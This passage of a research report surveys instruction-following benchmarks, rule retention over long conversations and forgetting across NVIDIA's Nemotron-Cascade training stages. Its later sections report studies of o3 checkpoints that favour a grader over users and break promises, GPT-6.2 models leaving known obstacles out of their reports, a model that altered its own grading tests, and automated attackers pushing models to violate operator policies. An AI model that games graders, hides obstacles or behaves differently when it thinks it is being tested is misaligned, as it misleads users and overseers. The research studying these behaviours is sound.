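| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |

AdvancedIF and ComplexBench grade answers against human-written lists of requirements. Training on IFTrain lowered both scores, which is consistent with the collapse into one-word answers, though the drops were small. With LIFT-Train, the median answer stayed above 380 words, and no high-scoring answer was shorter than 30 words. A version of LIFT-Train without outlines also avoided the collapse, so the content requirements are a more likely reason for the longer answers than the document format.

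LIFT-Train prevented the damage, but outside its own benchmark it gained about a point or less on every test. Its judge is also lenient. It accepted 45 of 78 answers that human annotators had marked as failing a requirement, so a model could in time learn to write text that satisfies the judge but not the requirements.

Combining a program with a judge may still be better than using either alone. *VerIF* (2025) used both and scored 84.5% on IFEval and 72.0% on CFBench, which grades answers against checklists. Without the judge, the scores fell to 74.7% and 59.0%. Without the program, the IFEval score fell to 76.2%, but the CFBench score rose by a point.

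### From one prompt to a conversation

An operator's rule has to hold for a whole conversation, and IFBench mostly tests a single answer to a prompt that states the rule. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, built a test from 273 conversations of up to ten turns. The model writes the next reply, and a judge model answers one yes-or-no question about it. The conversations fall into four groups:

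| Group | Conversations | What the reply must do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | Obey a rule from the first message |
| Inference memory | 113 | Use a relevant detail that the user mentioned earlier |
| Versioned editing | 41 | Revise the right version of a text or plan |
| Self-coherence | 50 | Stay consistent with the model's earlier replies |

In one retention example, a user planning a children's film festival rules out films with a UK rating of 15 or 18, then asks for historical films several messages later. In a memory example, the user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy while choosing a restaurant and later asks for dessert recipes. The user doesn't mention the allergy again, so the model has to work out that it is relevant to the recipes.

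Yang and colleagues report both tests in their March 2026 results for Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose reinforcement learning began with a stage on checkable constraints:

| Model | IFBench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (30 billion parameters) | 82.9 | 45.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion) | 71.5 | 38.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) | 72.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (35 billion) | 70.2 | 60.0 |

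NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores almost 13 points higher than Qwen on IFBench and almost 15 points lower on MultiChallenge. Nemotron 3 Nano, which comes from the same pretrained model as Nemotron-Cascade 2, scores lower than it on both tests. This is evidence against the idea that constraint training made Nemotron-Cascade 2 worse at conversation. Constraint training may still have weakened the model in ways that other stages made up for, but the table contains no evidence of this.

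The reversal more likely comes from differences in what the tests require. Nemotron 3 Super has four times as many parameters as Nano, and scores 17 points higher on MultiChallenge but only one point higher on IFBench. This suggests that finding and connecting details in a conversation depends more on a model's general ability, while satisfying one or two stated rules depends more on targeted training. The evidence is inconclusive because it comes from only four models, which differ in pretraining, data and size.

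The totals are also a weak measure of obedience, since only a quarter of the MultiChallenge conversations test a standing rule. Among the first models that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview had similar averages, 41.4% and 37.2%, but scored 58.6% and 34.3% on instruction retention. Yang and colleagues don't break down the scores by group, so Qwen's lead could come entirely from memory and editing.

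More recent scores show the same contrast between the tests. In late November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' independent leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. NVIDIA's small model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, had reached the same level in March by NVIDIA's own measurement. On Scale Labs' MultiChallenge leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol is first with 82.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon is second with 78.7%. Both are far above Nemotron-Cascade 2's 45.3% on that test.

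When Gemini 3 Pro led MultiChallenge with 65.7%, Scale Labs' *multichallenge update* found the largest improvements in inference memory and instruction retention. Versioned editing and self-coherence remained difficult.

### Tests that could detect a falling effect

Newer tests put many more requirements into one prompt. AdvancedIF has six to ten criteria per prompt on average, and ComplexConstraints has up to 40. LIFT-Bench, the test that accompanies LIFT-Train, attaches as many as 80 constraints to the sections of one document. GPT-5.5 satisfied 96% of these constraints on average, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano satisfied 59%.

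When the constraints applied to the whole answer instead, both models scored 71%, though there were far fewer constraints. The best of the 17 models, Kimi K3, averaged 84%. Goldstein and colleagues don't check whether the constraints in a prompt are compatible, so some of these failures may come from prompts that no answer could fully satisfy.

Adding constraints makes a test harder, but neither that nor rewording the prompts supplies the missing baseline. Zhou and colleagues reworded IFEval's prompts to avoid rewarding familiarity with one phrasing. But, as with the robots, a model can also get stable results across wordings by ignoring all of them.

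Several of these tests need only a small change to measure the instruction effect:

- On IFEval and IFBench, a developer can delete the constraint from each prompt and run the same checking program on the new answers.
- IFBench's multi-turn version already has an answer written without the constraint, followed by a request to rewrite it. If the tested model writes both answers, checking both gives the two rates.
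- On MultiChallenge's retention conversations, the judge reads only the final reply, so its question still works after the developer removes the rule from the first message.
- LIFT-Bench uses the same topics and outlines with few or many constraints. A constraint that appears only in the denser version can also be checked on answers to the sparser one.

Running such a pair at two checkpoints would give the four rates needed to detect a loss, as long as the developer calculates the effect separately for each constraint.

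## Instructions that contradict what the model was trained to do

A test does not need the unprompted baseline if it requires something that models almost never do on their own, such as making deliberate spelling mistakes. McMillan's test with code comments works this way. Such tests show how well an instruction overcomes a habit at one checkpoint, but not whether training weakened the instruction's effect.

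### Typos on purpose and advice without lists

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, started from the example answers that annotators write for supervised fine-tuning. These answers follow standard patterns: code has comments, advice comes in bullet points, and spelling is correct. The researchers reversed such patterns to get eight types of task. Experts wrote sample questions, language models generated more across 23 subject areas, and experts reviewed the results. The final set has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. The table gives scores on the English half, in percent:

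| Type | What the model has to do | o3 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-235B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Notice that every option offered is wrong | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Intentional flaws | Make a set number of typos or grammar mistakes | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | Write working code and leave comments out | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Unconventional formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without lists or separate paragraphs | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
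| Deliberate errors | Get exactly five of ten easy questions right | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Familiar-looking problems | Avoid the standard method when it doesn't fit | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Changed instructions | Follow an instruction that changes partway through | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answers | Answer from a premise that contradicts the facts | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| All | | 75.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

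The formatting tasks are the closest to a support desk that forbids lists. The best model on them, GPT-5, succeeded 72.7% of the time in English, and 15 of the 22 models failed more than half. (The paper's breakdown gives 198 coding tasks and 82 formatting tasks, but its overall scores come out right only if those two numbers are swapped, so formatting is probably the largest type.)

Language models scored the answers, and human experts checked the scores of two answers to each question. The first model used as a judge agreed with the experts 88% of the time. Agreement rose to 98% after the researchers picked the most accurate judge for each type of task and gave it more detailed marking instructions with examples.

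Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked 5th on IFEval but 15th on Inverse IFEval, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were near the top of both. A good score on ordinary instructions therefore does not reliably predict how well a model will follow instructions that contradict its training.

Zhang and colleagues blame supervised fine-tuning for what they call cognitive inertia. That is plausible, but they compared finished models rather than testing any model before and after fine-tuning. Some failures may have other causes. One prompt requires three sentences with one, two and three typos respectively, and a model can miscount even when it adds typos as instructed. One coding prompt requires a database command so short that a model might well leave out comments without being told to, so compliance there may overstate the effect of the instruction.

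Question correction hardly tests obedience, because a model can fail by following the prompt too closely. In one example, one workshop assembles 36 televisions a day and another assembles 40, and the question asks how many they assemble together in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a model that picks the nearest option is wrong.

Reasoning before answering generally helped, although on IFEval it lowered the scores of most models that Li and colleagues tested. The two Qwen models in the table were trained separately, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 allows a cleaner comparison because its reasoning can be switched on or off, and it too did better with reasoning on. Reasoning may let a model identify the conflict and plan around its habit, whereas a simple rule such as "no commas" needs no plan and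 may easily be lost during long reasoning.

### What operators and users may change

Few people need a model to make typos deliberately. Zhang and colleagues compare their questions to an IQ test, which also uses puzzles that don't come up in daily life. An operator's standing instructions are a more practical case, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents explaining which defaults those instructions can change.

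OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Some of OpenAI's own rules rank highest, followed by developers' instructions and then users' instructions. Guidelines on matters such as tone and formatting rank lowest, and both developers and users can change them.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets operators give the model a persona, restrict it to certain topics, and switch some defaults on or off. Users can make further changes within the operator's limits, such as asking for blunt criticism. Under either document, a support desk can forbid lists, so a model that uses them anyway also fails to do what its developer intended.

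### Keeping a rule for fifty turns

An operator's rule is of little use if the model stops following it partway through a conversation. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how long models keep following a rule. They collected 1,446 constraints that real users had given to chatbots, such as avoiding pronouns, and put them into simulated 50-turn conversations. In each turn, a simulated user with a particular job and interests asks an everyday question.

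Their method of selecting constraints provides much of the baseline that other tests lack, which is how often models satisfy a constraint without being told to. They gave four small models 100 tasks without the constraint, and kept the constraint only if each of three judge models found that at least 70% of the answers broke it. Compliance without the instruction is therefore at most about 30%. If the models under test have similar habits to the four small ones, 80% compliance means the instruction raised compliance by at least about 50 percentage points.

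An answer counted as correct if it satisfied every constraint then in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last, on average across 11 models and for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite:

| Constraints | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the first turn | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
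| Added or replaced at random | 27% | Up to 12% |

Part of the 63% is automatic, because the last answer has to satisfy three constraints and the first only one. A model that obeys each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would drop from 90% on the first answer to 73% on the last.

A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so these drops in accuracy can't come from forgetting in training. The models could also still follow rules late in a conversation. When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, though it then declined faster than before. Repeating a constraint after the reasoning helped Qwen3-32B on MathIF, so an operator could similarly try repeating the rule every few turns.

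The absolute scores are less reliable than the trend. When tested on single answers, the judge wrongly rejected about 12% of answers written to satisfy a constraint and accepted fewer than 1% of those written to break one. If these errors were independent, a model that always obeyed three constraints could score as low as 69%. The errors could explain a decline over 50 turns only if the judge made more mistakes on later answers, but it marked each turn separately.

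Canaverde and colleagues tested rules that users set. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tests custom policies of the kind that an operator might write, and includes conversations in which an automated attacker plans how to make the model break them. The table gives the percentage of policies that each model seriously violated:

| Model | Adversarial conversation | Ordinary conversation | Single message |
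|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Conversation alone made little difference to five of the six models, but pressure from the attacker made a large difference. The attacker had five strategies for each policy, and the policy counted as violated if any of them succeeded. GPT-4o's score of 25.1% therefore means the average strategy worked between 5% and 25% of the time. These are older models. The scores also count only the most serious violations, so they probably wouldn't reflect a gradual drift away from a formatting rule.

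### Em dashes and missing files

ChatGPT used em dashes so often that many people took them as a sign of machine-written text. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that the chatbot ignored requests to avoid them. On 14 November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would now comply if users made the request in their custom instructions, a setting that applies to every conversation. According to the technology site Digital Trends, the rule works only from the settings page, and the same request in an ordinary message may still fail.

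Users had tried the same instruction before without success, so OpenAI must have changed the model or the way ChatGPT passes custom instructions to it. Altman didn't say which, and he gave no figures. He described a rise in the instruction effect. For example, if 80% of answers contained em dashes without the instruction, and the share with it fell from 75% to 5%, the effect would have grown from 5 percentage points to 75, while people who didn't use the instruction would have noticed no change.

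The other example involves honesty. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which is when a model doesn't report something that blocked its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the main finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, a coding agent might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

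Those instructions don't change the models' parameters, so the models can evidently report obstacles but often don't unless told to. A business that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't get the Codex instructions automatically, just as the line about goblins protected only Codex users. Answers the model writes without the instructions could also carry the omissions into later training data.

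A written correction can also become too weak as training continues. The log-odds of a behaviour with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50% and has no upper limit. Suppose that an instruction lowers the log-odds of using a list by 4.4, however strong the habit is:

| | Lists without the instruction | Lists with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
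| After further training | 99% | 55% | 44 points |

Further training raised the log-odds of the habit from 2.2 to 4.6, so the instruction no longer outweighs it. The instruction still lowers the log-odds by the same amount, but its effect in percentage points fell by almost half. A developer who sees such a fall would do better to weaken the habit than to train the model to read instructions more carefully. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has published both rates for em dashes or for unreported obstacles.

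### A habit, or a guess about the grader

A model might ignore an instruction out of habit, as described above, or because it predicts that a grader will prefer the forbidden behaviour. *Physics of RL* called the second case reward-seeking. If the grader does prefer lists even when the prompt forbids them, a model that writes lists out of habit and one that seeks reward will produce the same answers and get the same training scores.

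Some transcripts fit the second explanation closely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A user asks for an odd number, metadata reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user. The example is limited evidence, because they chose it for being striking and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its action. To get better evidence, they changed what the model believes about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

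The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the new belief is true. They didn't put the belief in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents describe what the grader prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

Changing one belief turned out not to be enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In early trials the researchers saw models make this kind of inference. Their solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and the developer $D$ prefers its opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is how often feature $f$ appears, the measure is

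$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The measure is zero for a habit that doesn't depend on either authority. For their main results on coding style, the researchers convert both rates to log-odds so that changes can still show up when a behaviour's rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

The researchers first tested the method on copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests, except with the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They think this happened because the original model already leaned towards graders and the training of that copy was weak.

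They then examined four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The documents set OpenAI's grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one rewarding task completion and the other honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, along with what each explanation predicts:

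| | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Same rate | Same rate | 0 |
| Follows leadership | Low | High | Negative |
| Follows the grader | High | Low | Positive |
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | +16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | +78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. A belief about the grader was enough to lower that rate to 9%, so the behaviour was less fixed than it could have looked from observation alone. A second task, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report, also produced a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

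The trend was similar for neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during the run relative to that of users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The balance among those three changed much less, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The grader's influence clearly grew on short Python problems, but the results were mixed on longer programming exercises.

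Training that rewards cheating also strengthens the tendency to favour the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to alter the tests that graded its code. On short Python tasks, this version's average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training raised the difference from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

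This is stronger evidence of change during training than Inverse IFEval provides, because it compares checkpoints of one run. But it concerns the influence of beliefs about a grader, not of an instruction in the prompt. It also comes from one model family and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents creates a slightly different model, and Højmark and colleagues didn't check broadly for side effects.

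The same method could test whether a model ignores a "no lists" rule out of habit or because it believes the grader likes lists. A developer would train one copy of the model to believe that the grader likes lists and users prefer plain text, and another to believe the reverse, then give both the same prompts that forbid lists. If both copies used lists equally often, habit would be the better explanation. If only the first used them, the model would be following the grader's preference. Finding no difference would be convincing only if the copies also applied their new beliefs in tasks, and Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recalled a planted fact when asked directly but failed to apply it in a task.

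Simpler evidence is ambiguous because the Codex instructions would reduce unreported obstacles both in a model that merely has a habit of writing upbeat reports and in one that treats the instructions as a clue to what a grader will check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, leans towards the second explanation. He finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted, though this is an impression from using the model, not a measurement.

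High scores on instruction tests don't rule out reward-seeking either. The released o3 had the best overall score on the English half of Inverse IFEval, but a model that recognises a test of obedience can earn a high score by obeying. Højmark and colleagues show similar behaviour in GPT-5.5, which treated a choice between a grader's preferred code style and the user's as a test and picked the user's.

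### Defaults that should resist instructions

Some behaviours shouldn't change with instructions. If an operator tells a coding agent to leave obstacles out of its reports and the agent obeys, the person who relies on its work may ship software that doesn't run. Anthropic's constitution gives users some protections that operators can't override. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and never deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human. For these behaviours, the ideal instruction effect is close to zero, meaning that Claude behaves this way whether or not the operator forbids it.

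An average compliance score counts that resistance as failure. A fairer evaluation would report one score for conventions that operators may change and another for defaults that they may not. Separate scores would also show whether training a model to refuse some instructions makes it less responsive to harmless ones, which is possible because other habits spread easily.

Developers could abuse this argument by defending any stubborn habit as a principle. The part of Inverse IFEval that asks for deliberate errors shows where the line between habit and principle might fall. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on that part of the English test, and Claude Opus 4 scored 90.3%. A trained reluctance to state falsehoods might explain some of the low scores, but the user has asked for wrong answers, so nobody is deceived. Honesty is therefore no reason for a model to refuse, and it is even less of a reason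 to use bullet points when the user has asked for none.

A default can also look more reliable than it is. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but 13% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Testing only the first condition would have made the model look honest.

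## One domain after another: Nemotron-Cascade and catastrophic forgetting

Instead of mixing all their tasks, developers can train on them in turn, for example on conversation, then maths, then code. This keeps the tasks from competing within a stage, but a later stage can overwrite what an earlier one taught. Most of the evidence on this concerns whole skills rather than specific instructions. A pair of NVIDIA pipelines offers more direct evidence on instructions, because NVIDIA published compliance rates after every stage of the first pipeline, though not how often the model would comply without being instructed.

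### Protecting old skills

McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989, under the name catastrophic interference, in neural networks that learned tasks in sequence. In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most to the old task:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

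Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of parameter $i$ after the old task, $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the old skill is to that parameter, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. For the maths loss in the earlier example, $50x^2 + 0.5y^2$, the penalty for a change in $x$ would be about a hundred times the penalty for the same change in $y$.

EWC limits how much the model's parameters change. More recent work suggests that changes in the model's outputs predict forgetting better than changes in its parameters, and that reinforcement learning keeps the output changes small even when the training objective doesn't explicitly require it.

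### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Suppose a model gives a correct answer in prose 40% of the time, a correct answer as a list 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportion, the model ends with 80% prose and 20% lists. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is then $\ln(1/0.5) = 0.69$. Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples that all use lists would lead to 100% lists and a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$. Both models always answer correctly, but the second diverges from the original policy more than three times as much.

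Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the fully accurate policy closest to the starting model keeps only that model's correct answers, in their original proportions. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy gradient methods such as GRPO converge to this policy. Real training can depart from this result. The closest policy would keep the starting ratio between equally successful formats, but the Echo Chamber models often dropped all but one. A model can therefore stay close enough to its starting point to keep its old skills and still lose a format.

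Shenfeld and colleagues first measured how forgetting relates to distance from the starting model in a small network that had learned two image tasks. They trained it further on one task, labelling a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, and tracked its accuracy on the other, recognising clothes. A curve based on KL divergence from the starting model alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), and the same curve fit both supervised and reinforcement learning. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

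They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry or tool use, with dozens of training settings. GRPO without a KL penalty left scores on older tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. Here the curve explained 71% of the variation. Because the divergence is measured on the new task's prompts, a developer can monitor it without keeping data from the old tasks.

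The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, averaged over the starting model's outputs, but the proof concerns the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. This made little difference in the image experiment, where the second measure still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting. A bigger limitation for this report is that forgetting was measured as a drop in the average score on six general tests. IFEval was only one of the six, so the average could hide a large drop in compliance.

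Two further experiments support distance as the explanation. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the starting model's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, they compared methods that differed in whether they sampled from the current model and whether they lowered the probability of wrong answers. Only the sampling made a difference, and a method that trained only on the current model's right answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO.

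*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits on-policy data, and finds that approximately on-policy data can be enough. Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when the researchers generated fresh examples from the current model at the start of each epoch, but severe forgetting when all the examples came from the original model. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the distance argument, because the original model's own correct answers should be the closest target available. Repeated training on a fixed set of texts may teach the model those particular texts, which would move it further from the original model than the argument assumes.

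### Forgetting over seven tasks

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, tested longer sequences by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in turn. The forgetting column gives the average fall from each task's best score, in percentage points. The last two columns give scores on tests of general knowledge and of whether the model invents objects that aren't in a picture. In both tests, the model reasons before it answers.

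| Training | Average over seven tasks | Forgetting | MMLU-Pro | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – | 47.5 | 86.6 |
| Supervised | 54.0 | 10.4 | 30.6 | 81.4 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | 2.3 | 48.3 | 88.5 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 59.5 | – | 45.2 | 74.2 |

GRPO had a better average than supervised fine-tuning, but it didn't learn every task better. On questions about medical images, GRPO rose from 21.8% to 41.3%, while supervised fine-tuning reached 62.2%.

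The last row shows that the KL penalty wasn't what protected the seven tasks. That doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*, because a model can stay close to its starting point without a penalty, and Lai and colleagues tested the penalty but didn't measure how far the model moved. But without the penalty, later stages became unstable and needed several restarts, and the POPE score with reasoning fell by 12 points.

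Lai and colleagues propose a different explanation. GRPO makes no update when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, so it doesn't change the model on prompts it has mastered or can't yet solve, whereas supervised fine-tuning always pushes the model towards the example answer. This difference may help, but the chemistry experiment suggests that it isn't essential. The simpler method there reinforces right answers even when every answer in a group is right, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO.

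### NVIDIA's first pipeline

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, applied sequential training to models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues changed the order three months later for Nemotron-Cascade 2. Both pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning and then run these stages:

| Stage | First pipeline, December 2025 | Second pipeline, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
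| 1 | Human preference | Instruction following |
| 2 | Instruction following | Science questions, tool use and structured output together |
| 3 | Maths | On-policy distillation, which combines the skills of several earlier checkpoints |
| 4 | Competitive programming | Human preference |
| 5 | Software engineering | Long documents |
| 6 | – | Competitive programming |
| 7 | – | Software engineering |

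The human preference stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores each rollout. In the instruction-following stage, a program checks constraints such as word limits.

Wang and colleagues give four reasons to expect little forgetting. The model generates its own training outputs, so an old behaviour keeps appearing in them while it still earns reward. The reward depends on the outcome, not exact wording, so training doesn't force the model to imitate a new style. Rewards in different domains also tend to favour the same behaviour. For example, inventing fewer facts improves answers in almost every domain. Finally, the developers kept the domains' prompts as distinct as they could and trained on general domains before specialised ones. They removed maths and competitive programming from the preference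 stage after an early run with maths prompts scored 2% lower on AIME 2025.

According to Nemotron-Cascade, a model may still forget when a new domain's reward sharply conflicts with an old one, particularly when the prompts are similar. The paper's example is a reward for concise answers followed by one for detailed, step-by-step reasoning.

The exception appeared in Nemotron-Cascade's first stage. The table covers two 8-billion-parameter models, one that always reasons before answering and one that can also answer directly. ArenaHard uses a judge model to approximate human preference.

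| After | IFEval, reasoning model | IFEval, dual-mode model | ArenaHard, dual-mode model | AIME 2025, dual-mode model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.3 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 72.8 |
| Human preference | 45.5 | 50.1 | 90.1 | 75.0 |
| Instruction following | 83.3 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Maths | 84.7 | 92.1 | 87.0 | 81.9 |
| Competitive programming | 83.1 | 90.7 | 87.8 | 80.5 |
| Software engineering | 83.7 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 80.1 |

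Preference training made both models fail about 112 more of IFEval's 541 prompts, while nearly every other score improved. The 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score fell from 69.8% to 56.2%. The training used strictly on-policy GRPO, so learning from its own outputs doesn't by itself prevent a model from getting worse at following instructions.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the overlap between the preference prompts and IFEval's prompts, and to a reward model that favours qualities that conflict with strict constraints. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report a run without the overlapping prompts to test it. However, scores on IFBench, which tests less familiar constraints, rose slightly in the same stage, from 21.2% to 24.5% for the dual-mode model. The model may have followed too few of IFBench's constraints before this stage to show a similar loss.

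These compliance rates include answers that satisfy a constraint by accident. Preference training also made answers shorter, which changes how often that happens, so the instruction effect could have fallen by more or less than 21 points.

Instruction training more than recovered the lost points, and scores stayed within 2 points of the new level through the later stages, although none of those stages rewarded general obedience to constraints. The maths stage raised IFEval slightly, whereas maths training made Fu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B less compliant. However, IFEval attaches its rules to everyday requests, which are quite unlike competition problems, so the scores don't show whether the model would obey the same rules while solving an equation, as MathIF requires.

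The instruction stage caused a loss of its own, because checking constraints alone ignores quality, as with the one-word chapter. For the models that always reason, Wang and colleagues combined the two rewards. An answer that breaks a constraint earns 0. One that meets them all earns 1 plus a bonus between 0 and 1, which depends on how the reward model scores it relative to its group. An answer that meets the constraints earns 1.73 if it scores one standard deviation above the group's average, and 1.27 if it scores one below. Human preference therefore affects the ranking of answers that meet the constraints, but can't raise an answer that breaks one above them. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's ArenaHard score fell from 89.9 to 86.3.

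For the dual-mode model, Nemotron-Cascade restricted instruction-following training to direct answers because these seemed less likely to exploit the checker. It also reports "much worse results" when instruction following was trained before human preference, but gives no figures.

### Why instructions moved to the front

Yang and colleagues nevertheless adopted that order in the second pipeline. They found that instruction training can harm human preference scores, while their later preference training has a "negligible impact" on instruction scores, so it makes sense to run instruction training first and let preference training repair the damage. The early stage also produces a checkpoint that follows instructions well, which can serve as a teacher for on-policy distillation. They think no order is best for every model, and that better fine-tuning data and harder tasks had changed how theirs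 behaved.

Later in the same report, they write that preference training can "partially trade off" against instruction following. The two statements are compatible if the first describes the preference stage they finally used and the second describes what such training can do more generally. That stage was much gentler than its predecessor:

| | First pipeline | Second pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | About 800 | About 30 |
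| Rollouts in total | About 819,000 | About 61,000 |
| KL penalty | None | 0.03 |
| Reasoning before the answer | Always, or in half the prompts for the dual-mode model | Always |
| Reward model | Gives each answer a score | Reasons about two answers and compares them |

Yang and colleagues include the penalty to preserve abilities in other domains, although they set it to zero in the instruction stage. They also tried preference training on a mixture of reasoned and direct answers. This improved some results slightly but damaged instruction following so much that they couldn't fully recover the earlier gains. They chose a recipe that avoided most of this trade-off.

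Dropping direct answers can't fully explain the difference between the pipelines, because the first pipeline's reasoning model never used them in its preference stage and still lost 21 points on IFEval. The short run, the penalty and the new reward model may also have contributed. A short run with a penalty should keep the KL divergence small, which would fit *RL's Razor*, but neither report compares KL divergence with the change in compliance.

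The published scores only partly support "negligible". IFBench was 83.1% after instruction training and 82.9% in the final model. Distillation came before the preference stage, so it can't have hidden any damage from that stage. But the multi-domain stage had raised IFBench further, so the score may have risen and then fallen. The main results also omit IFEval, the test that showed the first pipeline's loss.

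### Two operators, one question

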